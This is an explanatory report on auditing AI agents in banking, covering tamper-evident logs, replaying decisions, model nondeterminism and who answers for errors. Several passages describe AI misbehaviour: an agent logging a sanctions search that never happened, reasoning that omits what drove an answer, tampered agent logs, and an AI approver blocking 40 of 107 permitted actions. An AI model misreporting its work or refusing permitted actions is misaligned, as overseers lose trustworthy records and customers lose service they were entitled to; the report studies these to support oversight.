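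An administrator who controls the whole log can do that in seconds. Cutting off the end is even easier because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) notes, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If somebody removes entry 3, the first two entries still pass verification, and the record no longer shows that the account was opened.

The bank can make tampering detectable by sending the log's latest hash and number of entries to an outsider, such as its external auditor, every hour. If anyone later changes an earlier entry, the log will no longer match the outsider's record. Without this step, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an append-only log still requires trust in the operator who runs it.

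Even a well-protected hash chain cannot prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything that happened. If an agent reports a sanctions search that never took place, the false entry still receives a valid hash. A tamper-evident log therefore reveals only later changes to the record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for such logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

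### Comparing the agent's log with another system's

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested these limits on coding agents by altering the *harness*, the software that runs an agent and writes its log. In 14 runs the log left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it included a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

Logs can also omit entries without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, sometimes rejected a model's reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs with one model, and the logs still looked complete.

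Reading a log carefully is an unreliable way to detect alterations. When Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs, the AI reader that best distinguished altered logs from originals flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. Comparing each log with a second one kept outside the harness worked much better. In one set of runs, this exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The logs came from coding agents in a test environment, so a bank should not expect exactly the same rates, but the method suits banking well.

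A bank's account system, identity service and sanctions system already keep independent records. Every morning, the example bank can check that each account opened the day before has a matching approval, and that each opening in the agent's log has a matching account. The team that runs the agent should not be able to edit the other systems' records, because it could then alter both sides of the comparison.

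The agent also needs its own login. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent's signed log lists three emails while the mail system shows four. An auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because people used the same email account.

Some actions may not pass through any independent system. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes monitoring each channel through which agents act and numbering the messages, so that a missing record appears as a gap in the sequence. This method can't detect actions on unmonitored channels, so the bank still has to block those channels.

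### Deleting personal data without breaking the record

Auditors want complete records that nobody can change, but data protection law requires a bank to hold no more personal data than it needs and to delete it when the reason for keeping it ends. The amending law published by the Council of the EU (2026) confirms that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the AI Act. During the anti-money-laundering retention period, Keller cannot require the bank to erase her identity checks. She may have a stronger claim to have the bank erase material that no law requires it to keep, such as an agent's speculative notes about her spending.

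The bank can limit the conflict by copying less. Fatouros and colleagues store references to sensitive evidence where feasible instead of duplicating it in every log. The entry for Keller's payslip could contain the document's location and hash, which would let an auditor confirm that the file is the one the bank used. This works only if the bank keeps the payslip for as long as the record depends on it.

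Deleting whole entries when their retention period ends would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* instead encrypts the personal details and calculates the chain from hashes and decisions. When the details are due for deletion, the software erases the encrypted text and adds an entry recording the erasure, and the rest of the chain can still be verified.

Some personal details can be recovered from the remaining hashes by guessing. There are only about 40,000 plausible birth dates, so a computer could hash them all and find the match almost instantly. The bank can prevent this by including a secret random value in each hash and destroying that value along with the data. It should also delete the link between the case number and Keller's name.

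If the bank prefers to delete old entries entirely, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives two options. The bank can keep enough hashes to verify the remaining entries, or accept a date before which nobody can check whether the record is complete.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

Agents often write out their reasoning before proposing an action. This text is more output from the same model and may omit whatever determined the answer, even though it can look like a statement of reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and examined cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better, but a bank would have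 to test that on its own decisions.

Dai and colleagues' 2026 experiment examined a related problem, how readily readers accept an agent's words. Fourteen runs contained an invented sentence, and when an AI reader was asked what had happened in them, it quoted that sentence as the agent's own report every time. AI readers also overestimated how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. The study did not measure whether a model's reasoning reflects what caused its answer.

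An agent's incomplete explanation can lead a lender to send a false refusal letter. Suppose an agent recommends refusing an overdraft and writes that the applicant's income is irregular, but would have recommended refusal because of her address even if her income were regular. If the lender copies the agent's explanation into the letter, it breaks Regulation B. Guda and colleagues' design does not remove this risk. The step that makes the decision also supplies the recorded factors, and a model may run inside that step, so even a complete record could contain the wrong factors.

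It is safer to take the reasons for a decision from the rule or person that determines it. If a written rule refuses applicants under 18, the reason is the applicant's age, and the software can prove which rule applied. If an officer decides, she should write her own reasons and cite the documents she relied on. People can rationalise too, but an auditor can question her and compare her reasons with the file. The agent's reasoning is still worth storing, labelled as the agent's output, because it can reveal mistakes such as treating an unanswered letter as confirmation of employment. Testing whether a fact affected a decision usually requires running the case again with that fact changed (see "Replaying a past decision").

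### Two records of the same account opening

The table shows what the invented bank might store if an officer approved Keller's account, and if software did. All the details are illustrative.

| | Human-gated | Straight-through |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Application 4471: open a current account, outgoing payments up to £500 | The same |
| Proposed by | Onboarding agent, with software and model versions, Saturday 21:40 | The same |
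| Facts and their sources | Identity confirmed by the identity service; no match in the sanctions system, with list version and number of names; payslip by reference and hash | The same |
| Rules in force | Version 12, which requires an officer | Version 12, which allows automated approval |
| Approved by | Officer Jane Marsh, Monday 09:31, eight minutes after opening the file | Policy engine, Saturday 21:41 |
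| Authority | Marsh's written power to approve current accounts, valid that day | Permission for automated approval, signed by the head of onboarding |
| What the approver used | Saved copy of the screen, with warnings and source documents | Values the engine received, and 12 of the 100 openings allowed that hour |
| Reason | Marsh's note that the payslip and the employer's details agree | Result of each rule |
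| Approval covers | Hash of the exact request | Hash of the exact request |
| Result, from the account system | Account opened Monday 09:32; hash matches | Account opened Saturday 21:41; hash matches; payments blocked until Sunday's second sanctions search |

When an action needs human approval, the record should show that Marsh made the decision and had the authority to make it. The approval system should record her decision under her own login, because an agent's note that "the user confirmed" doesn't prove that she did. Zhao similarly distinguishes a confirmation in an agent's chat window from a permission that a separate server issues for one exact action. On authority, IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisation chart does not prove oversight, and calls for evidence of the named reviewer, their power to decide, what triggers their intervention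 and where they can escalate a case.

The saved screen proves that the evidence was available to Marsh, and eight minutes is consistent with reading it, but no entry can show what Marsh understood. The bank should therefore also keep the results of its planted-error tests from the same period, which show how often officers caught mistakes in similar files.

The straight-through record needs far more evidence about the rules than the record of an officer's review does, but none about attention. The bank has to keep the full text of version 12, the name of whoever approved it, the test results, and proof that every server was running it on Saturday night. It also needs evidence that the agent could not reach the account system by another route, and the results of later sampling. One set of these documents covers all 800 routine applications, but the bank needs separate evidence of review for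 each file an officer handles.

If Keller's payslip turns out to be forged, an auditor can open the saved screen in the first record and judge whether Marsh should have noticed. The second record shows exactly which checks the software made, so the auditor will ask why the bank had no check for forged payslips and who decided it didn't need one.

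## Replaying a past decision

An auditor can read Maria Keller's record to see how the bank came to open her account. To find out whether the same system would open it again, the bank has to rerun the system with the same inputs. To find out whether a lower salary would have changed the outcome, it has to rerun the system with a lower salary. People call all three exercises "replay", so a bank that promises an examiner "full replay" should first check which of them it can perform.

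| Task | What the bank does | Questions it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Reads the stored records without running the model | Customer: why did you refuse me? Examiner: on what facts, under which rules and on whose authority? |
| Re-execution | Runs the system again on the stored inputs | Examiner: does the system treat the same case the same way each time? |
| Changed-input test | Runs the system again with one fact altered | Customer: what would have got me the account? Examiner: did the reason in your letter drive the decision, or did his nationality? |

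Reconstruction is still possible after a provider has withdrawn the model, but the other two tasks need a working copy of the system that made the decision. Running today's system on an old file shows only what the bank would decide now.

A rerun can use live or frozen tools, and *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) builds this distinction into a protocol for rerunning agents in finance. In a live rerun, the agent queries the credit bureau again, so a different decision may come from the agent or from a changed credit file. In a controlled replay, software gives the agent the stored answers. If the agent makes a query it did not make the first time, there is no stored answer, and the bank needs a rule for what to do. The safest is to stop the run and record where it diverged, because a live answer would mix new data with old.

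### Why the same inputs can give a different answer

A language model produces its output one token at a time. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next token, and the software picks one partly at random, which is called *sampling*. The *temperature* setting controls the randomness, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. A *seed* is a number that makes the random picks repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed does not remove variation that comes from the arithmetic or the server.

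Hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces this mainly to how shared servers group requests. A server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. That order can change the result because computers keep a limited number of digits. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

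The same request from a bank can therefore produce slightly different numbers inside the model on a busy Monday than on a quiet Sunday. This usually doesn't affect the answer, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a Thinking Machines Lab test in which a large model at temperature zero gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests.

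Hardware can also affect a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested different batch sizes and different numbers and types of graphics chips. Accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9% across 12 such set-ups, according to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

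Engineers can remove the batching effect by making the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's version slows the main calculations by about 20%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the method into open-source software for running models. A bank can use the method only if it runs the model itself or its provider agrees. Exact results are also tied to one type of chip, so a bank that must answer questions about a decision five years later would still need that type of chip to replay it exactly.

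Sanctions lists and credit files change, so a live tool may return different data during a replay, which can change the decision. The provider may also have replaced the model, and no seed or server setting can undo that.

### How much financial agents drift

Khatchadourian and Franco tested five models on answering questions about banks' annual reports, writing client summaries and composing database queries. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for a total of 480 runs, and counted outputs that matched character for character. At temperature zero, two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters produced identical outputs every time. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 75% on the annual reports and 100% on the other tasks. GPT-OSS-120B scored 12.5% on all three tasks.

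They conclude that only the small models suit regulated work such as credit decisions, but their data don't support such a broad rule. Sixteen matching runs are compatible with a true match rate as low as 81%, and they tested only one model of the largest size. The servers hosting that model may have caused its outputs to vary, which would fit Thinking Machines Lab's explanation better than size does. Two outputs can also differ only by a comma and lead to the same decision. However, one of their remedies is easy and worth copying. They use software to sort the retrieved passages into a fixed order, so that a rerun receives the same input.

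For a bank, repeating the same decision matters more than repeating the same wording. *Replayable Financial Agents* covers 2,957 runs on invented compliance alerts and data errors. On the alerts, which resemble onboarding work, six models that used tools made the same decision in every run for 68% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. On the data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision in 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. When a trade price was negative, it quarantined the record in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a person in only one. Some of the agreement may be artificial, because the test software filled in a default decision whenever it could not read the model's answer.

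The number of reruns also affects these figures. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of refusing an applicant and otherwise refers the case to a specialist. The chance that all runs agree is 73% for three runs (0.9³ + 0.1³) and 43% for eight. Three matching reruns are therefore weak evidence that a decision is stable.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) repeated the exercise on newer models, running 100 cases three times each on GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. On average, about 95% and 94% of runs, respectively, gave the most common decision for their case. Only 52% and 45% followed the most common path when the comparison included each tool's inputs and outputs. Some of these differences were only in wording, but others changed the evidence. For example, one search by Sonnet 5 returned no history and a differently worded search returned a record of 50 earlier cases, yet the decision was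 the same both times.

Consistency is also a poor guide to correctness. *DFAH-Bench* tested two AI approvers on 108 invented banking situations with known rules. One gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time when a situation was repeated, but only 54.5% of its verdicts matched the rule. The other gave the same verdict 93.1% of the time, and 82.6% of its verdicts matched the rule. Some mismatches were harmless because the approver blocked an action it should have sent for review, and either verdict stops the action. But the more consistent approver blocked 40 of 107 permitted actions, while the other blocked none.

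### Han's verifiability gap

Han offers a theory of why past decisions become hard to defend, and four studies to support it. The *verifiability gap* is the shortfall between the verification that an agent's authority demands and the verification that the firm's retained evidence allows:

G = max(0, R − V)

The gap is the difference between the verification required (R) and the verification available (V). It is specific to one decision and one audit, so it depends on who is asking, what standard of proof they apply and how much time has passed. It does not depend on whether the decision was right, so a bank may have excellent evidence of an unfair refusal but be unable to substantiate a fair one.

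V has two components. *Explainability* is a faithful link from the decision back to the facts and rules that produced it, and *reproducibility* is the ability to rebuild the process. A bank can protect explainability by keeping good records, but reproducibility depends partly on the model's provider.

A past decision is harder to replay when it passed through a chain of agents. If one agent summarises an application, another rates the risk from the summary and a third decides, the third cannot recover an income detail that the first left out. Han uses information theory to derive a minimum for what the firm must keep, H(B) ≥ H(T | Y), where B is the retained record, T is the part of the process that matters to the auditor, Y is the final action and H measures uncertainty in bits. The record must hold at least as much information as the auditor would still lack about that part of the process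 after seeing the final action. A bank could meet this minimum by storing gigabytes of irrelevant logs, so meeting it does not guarantee that the decision can be replayed.

Han's first study tested what happens when a provider replaces a model. It used 32 constructed cases, eight each in credit, trading, AML and portfolio rebalancing, and four dated releases of Claude Opus that spanned 185 days. The second release reproduced the first release's usual decision in every case, a score of 1.000. The score then fell to 0.906 (29 of 32 cases). Every changed decision was more cautious, such as holding a share instead of buying it. Different cases changed in the third and fourth releases, so a bank could not have used the overall score to identify which old decisions it could no longer reproduce.

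Auditors might also want to set the temperature to zero, but Anthropic has withdrawn that option in Claude Opus 5, which rejects any request that uses it. The service never offered a seed. Han tested the effect of such controls on a small model run locally. With the temperature at zero, a single agent and a team of ten both repeated every decision. Without that setting, and with varying seeds, average agreement fell to 0.912 for the single agent and 0.794 for the team.

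Opus 5 was far more consistent than the small model. On its default settings, it departed from its usual decision once in 960 runs, and a dated release of Claude Haiku, at temperature zero, did so once in 320. Han treats both deviations as counterexamples, which show that a hosted model may fail to repeat a decision, because a single deviation is not enough to estimate how often this happens. In the Opus case, the model referred a credit application it usually approved and gave a plausible reason, so a reviewer who saw only that run would have had no cause for suspicion.

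The second study kept the small model and changed how many agents worked on each case. At temperature zero, the one-agent and ten-agent designs each repeated all their own decisions when rerun, but the two designs reached the same decision on only 16 of the 32 cases. A bank that splits one agent into ten may therefore change its policy in practice, even if its written rules stay the same.

Han then removed the temperature setting and increased the number of agents from one to 50. Agreement between repetitions fell from 0.912 to 0.750 at five agents, then rose to 0.875 at 40. By then the system escalated all eight AML cases, including some that the smaller designs had cleared. Escalating everything makes the results very easy to reproduce but useless for sorting alerts. Han's differentiation score, which is 0 when every case of a type gets the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly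 spread, fell from 0.324 to 0.086.

In the third study, Han used a standard credit-scoring formula rather than a language model. Han fitted it to 5,808 real records of home-equity credit, then refitted it to 7,745 records with the same code and thresholds. The two versions ranked 1,937 other applicants almost equally well, scoring 0.7901 and 0.7899 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, but 23 decisions changed. In case 2270, the risk score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, below the refusal threshold of 0.55, so a refusal became a referral. Each version gave the same decision whenever it was rerun, but a bank that had kept only the new version could not have reproduced the refusal. All 23 applicants had original scores within 0.0161 of a threshold, so a bank can predict which old decisions a refit puts at risk.

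For the fourth study, Han gave 32 of those real applications to small language models. A single agent at temperature zero gave the same decisions in the same words each time it was run. It also approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom the original formula had refused. The formula may have been wrong about some of the 12, but approving every applicant does not separate good credit risks from bad ones. With 50 agents and no fixed temperature, one model refused 30 of the 32 applicants and a larger one referred 30.

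These studies show ways replay can fail, but they don't measure how often it fails at banks. The first two rest on 32 constructed cases, and several arms use models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Claude Sonnet 5 also lost 68% of its differentiation in the largest of the three designs in which Han tested it. But adding agents lengthened the text and changed the team's layout as well as lengthening the chain, so the cause is uncertain. Han does not measure explainability or calculate G for any decision. The third study is the most dependable, because its method is exact and its sample is large, but its lesson, to keep old versions of a scoring formula, is the least surprising.

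### One refusal, replayed three ways

Suppose the invented bank refused an account to Paul Brandt, a market trader, in March, and he complains in November. The agent had recorded three facts from his application, and a written rule gave points for each.

| Recorded fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Regular payments expected from abroad | 30 |
| Cash-intensive business | 30 |
| Irregular income | 5 |

The rule is to propose refusal at 60 points or more, referral from 40 to 59, and opening an account below 40. Brandt scored 65, and Jane Marsh, the officer on duty, approved the refusal. The letter gave all three facts as reasons.

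Reconstructing the decision takes a few minutes. The record shows the facts, the version of the rule, Marsh's approval and the letter, and they are all consistent. It also shows that the only source for "cash-intensive business" was Brandt's own sentence, "I run a market stall," and that no document mentions cash. The examiner now knows what the bank did and has a reason to doubt that the business was cash-intensive.

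The bank first re-executes the rule, which gives 65 points every time. It then runs its archived copy of the March agent 20 times on the stored application and tool responses. In 13 runs the agent records a cash-intensive business. In the other seven it leaves the field blank, which lowers the score to 35, and the bank would have opened an account. Brandt's refusal was therefore partly a matter of chance. The bank's current agent leaves the field blank in all 20 runs. If the bank had kept only that agent, every rerun would have led to an account, and the bank could not have explained the March refusal.

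For the changed-input test, the bank first removes one fact at a time from the score. Without the irregular income, Brandt would have had 60 points and still been refused. Without one or the other of the remaining two facts, he would have had 35 points and received an account. The irregular income, which the letter gave as its third reason, therefore made no difference to the outcome.

Next, the bank edits the application to read "I run a market stall and take only cards." The archived agent now leaves the cash field blank in all 20 runs, so Brandt learns that he would have got the account if he had written that he takes only cards.

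The examiner also asks whether Brandt's foreign surname affected the result. With an English surname, the agent records a cash-intensive business in 12 of 20 runs, compared with 13 in the earlier test. The earlier test is a better comparison than the single result from March because the agent's answer varies from run to run, even with the same surname. A difference of one run is no evidence of bias, but a test this small could miss a moderate bias, so the bank should repeat it on many files.

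Changed-input tests have exposed influences that a record would not reveal. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian asked an AI approver about a customer-referral offer that had expired. It approved 18 of 20 requests that included the proposing agent's rationale and only 1 of 20 without it. Removing the rationale also shortened the input, which may explain part of the difference, but the result still supports hiding the agent's argument from a second model. In case 2270, Han used the same kind of test to confirm the stated reasons for a refusal. Three separate changes to the applicant's data each turned the refusal into a referral, as expected from those reasons.

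Nobody can rerun Marsh's approval, because she may not remember the file and by November she knows about the complaint. The bank can give the original file to another officer without revealing the outcome. This tests whether a competent colleague would have agreed with Marsh, but it doesn't show her reasons. Whatever the second officer concludes, the bank should ask Brandt how his customers pay and reconsider the application.

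### Preparing before an examiner asks

Brandt's case is easy to replay because the bank prepared for it in March. Five steps make that possible.

1. *Store what each tool returned.* A hash is not enough, because the bank needs the value itself to feed it back to the agent. It should also store whatever one agent passes to another.
2. *Pin the versions.* This covers the model, instructions, tools and rules, and the software that reads the model's answer. The bank should log the settings it actually sent. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, the logs for Claude models recorded a temperature of zero, although the requests had left the setting out.
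3. *Let a fixed rule make the final decision from recorded facts.* Anyone can recalculate Brandt's 65 points in ten years without a language model, provided the bank keeps every version of the rule. This does not make the facts correct, but it narrows the doubt to the facts.
4. *Keep a runnable copy where contracts allow.* For a model that the bank runs itself, this means the model's files, the serving software and a note of the chips. For a hosted model, the bank can negotiate notice of withdrawal and continued access for audits. A dated release name is not a copy, since the provider still controls the servers and settings.
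5. *Test replay regularly and before every model change.* Someone who did not work on the original cases should attempt all three tasks on a sample.

If the provider won't agree to the fourth step, Han can only run a model locally or delegate less. Running one locally can make decisions reproducible but worse. The model that approved all 32 applicants was perfectly reproducible, and a bank should not accept worse decisions just to be able to repeat them exactly.

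The test sample should include cases close to a threshold, where Han's changes occurred, and cases with different correct outcomes, so that a system that gives every case the same answer cannot pass. Before comparing runs, the bank must check that their records are complete. When Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from repeated records, the records still agreed perfectly. Averages can also hide problems, as in one set of 100 cases where a changed path in one case exactly offset a changed decision in another.

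Timing matters most for changed-input tests, because they can't be run once the old model is withdrawn. A bank with three months' notice should test its contested refusals, and a sample of the others, before the withdrawal. Testing every refusal may cost too much, since running each of five versions of a file 20 times takes 100 runs per refusal. The agent's authority should also be approved again when the model changes (see "Moving an action from human approval to automated approval, and back").

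### Should authority stop where the evidence stops?

Han concludes that a firm should delegate only as much authority as its retained evidence can support. One objection is that nobody can rerun a human decision either, and banks have always defended their officers' decisions with notes, reasons and testimony. The rules on records and refusal letters described in "Recording each action so that it can be audited" require evidence and accurate reasons, but they do not require a bank to run a model again.

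The objection to making re-execution a general condition for using agents is valid. Re-execution is not sufficient, as the lender that approved everyone shows, and it is not always necessary. If a fixed rule opened Keller's account using facts from the identity and sanctions services, the bank can explain the decision without re-running the agent.

But an auditor can question Marsh, whereas an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of what drove its decision. When the model's own judgement settles the outcome, the bank therefore has to find the cause by experiment, which requires the original model. A runnable copy also helps the bank find other applicants affected by the same mistake. If the agent tends to treat market stalls as cash businesses, every stallholder who applied that spring may have a complaint.

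Han suggests human approval as one way to reduce the evidence a firm needs, but this works only if the person actually makes the decision. Marsh approved Brandt's refusal based on a fact the agent had guessed, so explaining the refusal still requires explaining what the agent did. If a bank cannot reconstruct a decision, adding an officer's signature does not supply the missing evidence.

The evidence should grow with the consequences of the action. A request for a missing payslip needs only a log entry, while an account opening needs records that let the bank reconstruct the whole decision, including the rules in force at the time. If a refusal depends on a model's judgement, the bank should also be able to rerun the original system with changed inputs. If it cannot keep that system, an officer should make the judgement from the source documents.

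Nobody has yet measured R or V for a real decision, so a bank cannot use Han's formula to set the boundary. It can use a simple trial instead, in which an employee from another team is given the records of a refusal from a year ago and asked to explain the decision to the applicant. If she can't, the agent should not decide such cases.

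## Deciding who answers for an action

Paul Brandt, the market trader, was refused an account because an agent guessed that his stall takes cash. If he asks who is responsible, he could mean any of four things:

1. *Liability*: who has to pay if the refusal broke the law?
2. *Accountability*: which manager has to justify the bank's conduct to the regulator?
3. *Blame*: whose fault was it?
4. *Redress*: who has to explain the refusal to him and put it right?

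The answers can be different people, and some depend on how the bank approved the refusal. Suppose Brandt applied to the London branch. In the human-gated version, Jane Marsh approved the refusal, as before. In the straight-through version, the policy engine sends a refusal letter to anyone who scores 60 points or more, under a permission signed by the head of onboarding. In both versions, the agent makes the same guess and Brandt scores 65 points.

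| | Human-gated | Straight-through |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The bank | The bank |
| Accountability | The senior manager responsible for onboarding, for the quality of the human check | The same senior manager, for the rule, its limits and the remaining risk |
| Blame | Marsh, if she could have seen the error; otherwise whoever designed her work | Whoever approved the rule without testing the facts it relies on, or possibly nobody |
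| Redress | The complaints team, using Marsh's reasons | The complaints team, with a reviewer who can reverse the decision |

A British bank may generally choose its customers, so a mistaken refusal is not automatically unlawful. Brandt would have a claim if, for example, his nationality had counted against him, and he would normally bring it against the bank. In the United States, a student-loan lender paid $2.5 million in 2025 to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general over a model that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, according to Better Markets' *Response to Consultation*. The firm paid even though people had chosen to use the default rates of applicants' colleges as an input to the model.

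Brandt can seek redress even if the refusal was lawful. He can complain first to the bank, which has eight weeks to give a final response, and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman decides what is fair and also takes complaints from would-be customers. Brandt can also require the bank to correct the false entry about cash.

The mode of approval does affect one of his rights, because UK law lets him demand human intervention only if the decision was solely automated. He has that right in the straight-through version, but if Marsh's review counts as meaningful, he has no statutory right to have a second person review the decision. A weak gate could therefore leave him worse off than none, because Marsh missed the error and the bank may still claim that she was meaningfully involved. The bank can avoid this by offering the same review in both modes.

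### Blaming the person nearest the error

Marsh's name is on the refusal, which makes her the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

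One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control panel showed that the system had ordered a relief valve to close, but not that the valve was stuck open. The operators acted on what they saw and received much of the blame. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Public accounts emphasised pilot error more than how automation had reduced the pilots' practice.

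The person nearest the error is sometimes partly at fault. US accident investigators found that the operator of the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg had been looking at her phone. They also faulted Uber, the car's developer, for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved some blame for being distracted, but she was the only one held criminally responsible.

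A reviewer deserves blame for an error only if she had the knowledge, time and power to stop it. Marsh had the knowledge if her screen showed Brandt's sentence "I run a market stall" beside the field "cash-intensive business". If it showed only the completed field, she had no particular reason to doubt the entry. She had the time if her workload allowed her to read the file, and the power if she could reject the proposal without missing a target or needing her manager's permission. If any of the three was missing, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the screen, set the workload or wrote the target.

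A missed error is weak evidence of carelessness. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved an obviously dangerous command, so the bank should expect many ordinary officers to miss a subtle mistake. Before disciplining Marsh, the bank could ask several of her colleagues to review Brandt's file under the same conditions. If most of them approve the refusal, the bank should change those conditions.

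Marsh also needs a record that can protect her. Devin, in *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation*, argues that human oversight and the other usual controls do not always show why relying on a particular AI output was justified at the time. A note that Marsh checked the stall's card receipts, or that the bank gave her no way to check them, would help settle whether she deserves blame.

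### When no person decided the case

In the straight-through version nobody at the bank had heard of Brandt when the letter went out. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that with some machines there may be nobody to hold responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which means that they can foresee what it will do and can change it.
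2. A learning machine acts on rules that it has acquired from experience, which its makers did not write.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can therefore foresee what it will do in a new situation.
4. Neither has enough control to be responsible.
5. If the machine cannot bear responsibility either, nobody does.

Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning while they work. He concluded that society must either give them up, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. Most language models do not change between updates, but the third premise still largely holds for them, since the bank could not have foreseen what the agent would write about Brandt's stall.

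The argument's weakest step is from the third premise to the fourth. A bank that cannot predict a single output can still measure how often that type of output is wrong, limit what follows from it, or decide not to use the agent. The bank later reran the agent on Brandt's file. Doing the same with similar files before launch would have shown that the cash field was too unreliable to be the basis for a refusal. The head of onboarding controlled whether anyone ran that test and whether the rule used the field.

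The first premise is also plausible only for blame. Employers pay for staff mistakes that they could not have foreseen, and regulators hold firms accountable for weak controls regardless of who made the error. In October 2026, Rajesh Prasad, a director of Punjab National Bank, drew a parallel with lending, saying that banks take precautions but remain responsible when a loan turns bad (Mathur, *AI agents could transform banking, but risks remain, say industry experts*).

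The people who approved the rule, set its limits and accepted the remaining risk answer for a straight-through action. If tests show that 2% of automatic refusals are wrong and the bank issues ten a day, it will wrongly refuse about 73 people a year. Somebody has to sign off on that figure, explain why it is acceptable and decide how those people can get the decision reversed.

Part of the gap remains, because if the head of onboarding tested the agent properly and set sensible limits, and a new kind of error still harmed someone, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The philosopher John Danaher (2016) used the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it, and warned that such gaps encourage scapegoating. In such a case, the bank should be able to tell Brandt that it made a mistake and will fix it, and that no employee behaved badly.

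### What a British senior manager has to show

The UK has unusually explicit rules on which individual answers to the regulator. Under the Senior Managers regime, which has covered banks since 2016, regulators approve the people in a firm's top posts. Each of them has a statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. If one statement covers customer onboarding and another covers technology, the bank has to decide which of them includes an AI agent that onboards customers.

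A regulator can take action against a senior manager under the regime's duty of responsibility if it proves three things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred.
3. She did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach or stop it continuing.

The regulator bears the burden of proof. In 2016, Parliament dropped an earlier version of the rule that would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably. One mistaken refusal will rarely amount to a breach by the firm, but months of refusals based on guessed facts could show that its controls were inadequate.

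*Reasonable steps* are those a competent manager in the same post would have taken at the time, given what she knew or should have known. Under its guidance, the FCA considers whether she informed herself about the business, questioned what she was told, delegated to suitable people and supervised them, and acted promptly when problems appeared. She can delegate a task but remains responsible for overseeing it. None of this requires her to look at Brandt's application or understand how the model works internally.

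Suppose staff recheck 100 automatic refusals in May and reverse 12. If the senior manager received a report of this, suspended the rule and had the cause investigated, a single page of minutes may be good evidence of reasonable steps. If she received the report and did nothing until Brandt complained in November, it is evidence against her. If nobody sent her one, the regulator will ask why she did not demand it. A policy stating that "humans remain in control" would help her very little.

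For the onboarding agent, her evidence should include the signed decision to allow automatic refusals, the test results she saw, the error rate she accepted, the regular reports and her responses to them. The decision also needs a date and a review. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that, according to final guidance from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, agents' actions and capabilities can change when they get new tools or prompts. A test from January is therefore weak evidence about an agent that gained access to a new database in June.

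### Agents and models from suppliers

The bank's agent may run on one company's model inside another company's software. If a model update caused the wrong guess about Brandt, the bank might reasonably blame the supplier, but it would still have to answer to him and to the regulator. The Straits Times reports that Singapore's new guidelines take the same position on third-party AI.

A manager who relies on a supplier's assurances can fail to take reasonable steps. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by Sabis, a company in the same group, and many customers could not use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not ensured that TSB kept assessing Sabis's ability to do the work or obtained enough assurance that Sabis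 was ready. A manager who accepts an AI vendor's accuracy figure without testing it on the bank's own files is taking a similar risk, although the TSB case did not involve an AI agent.

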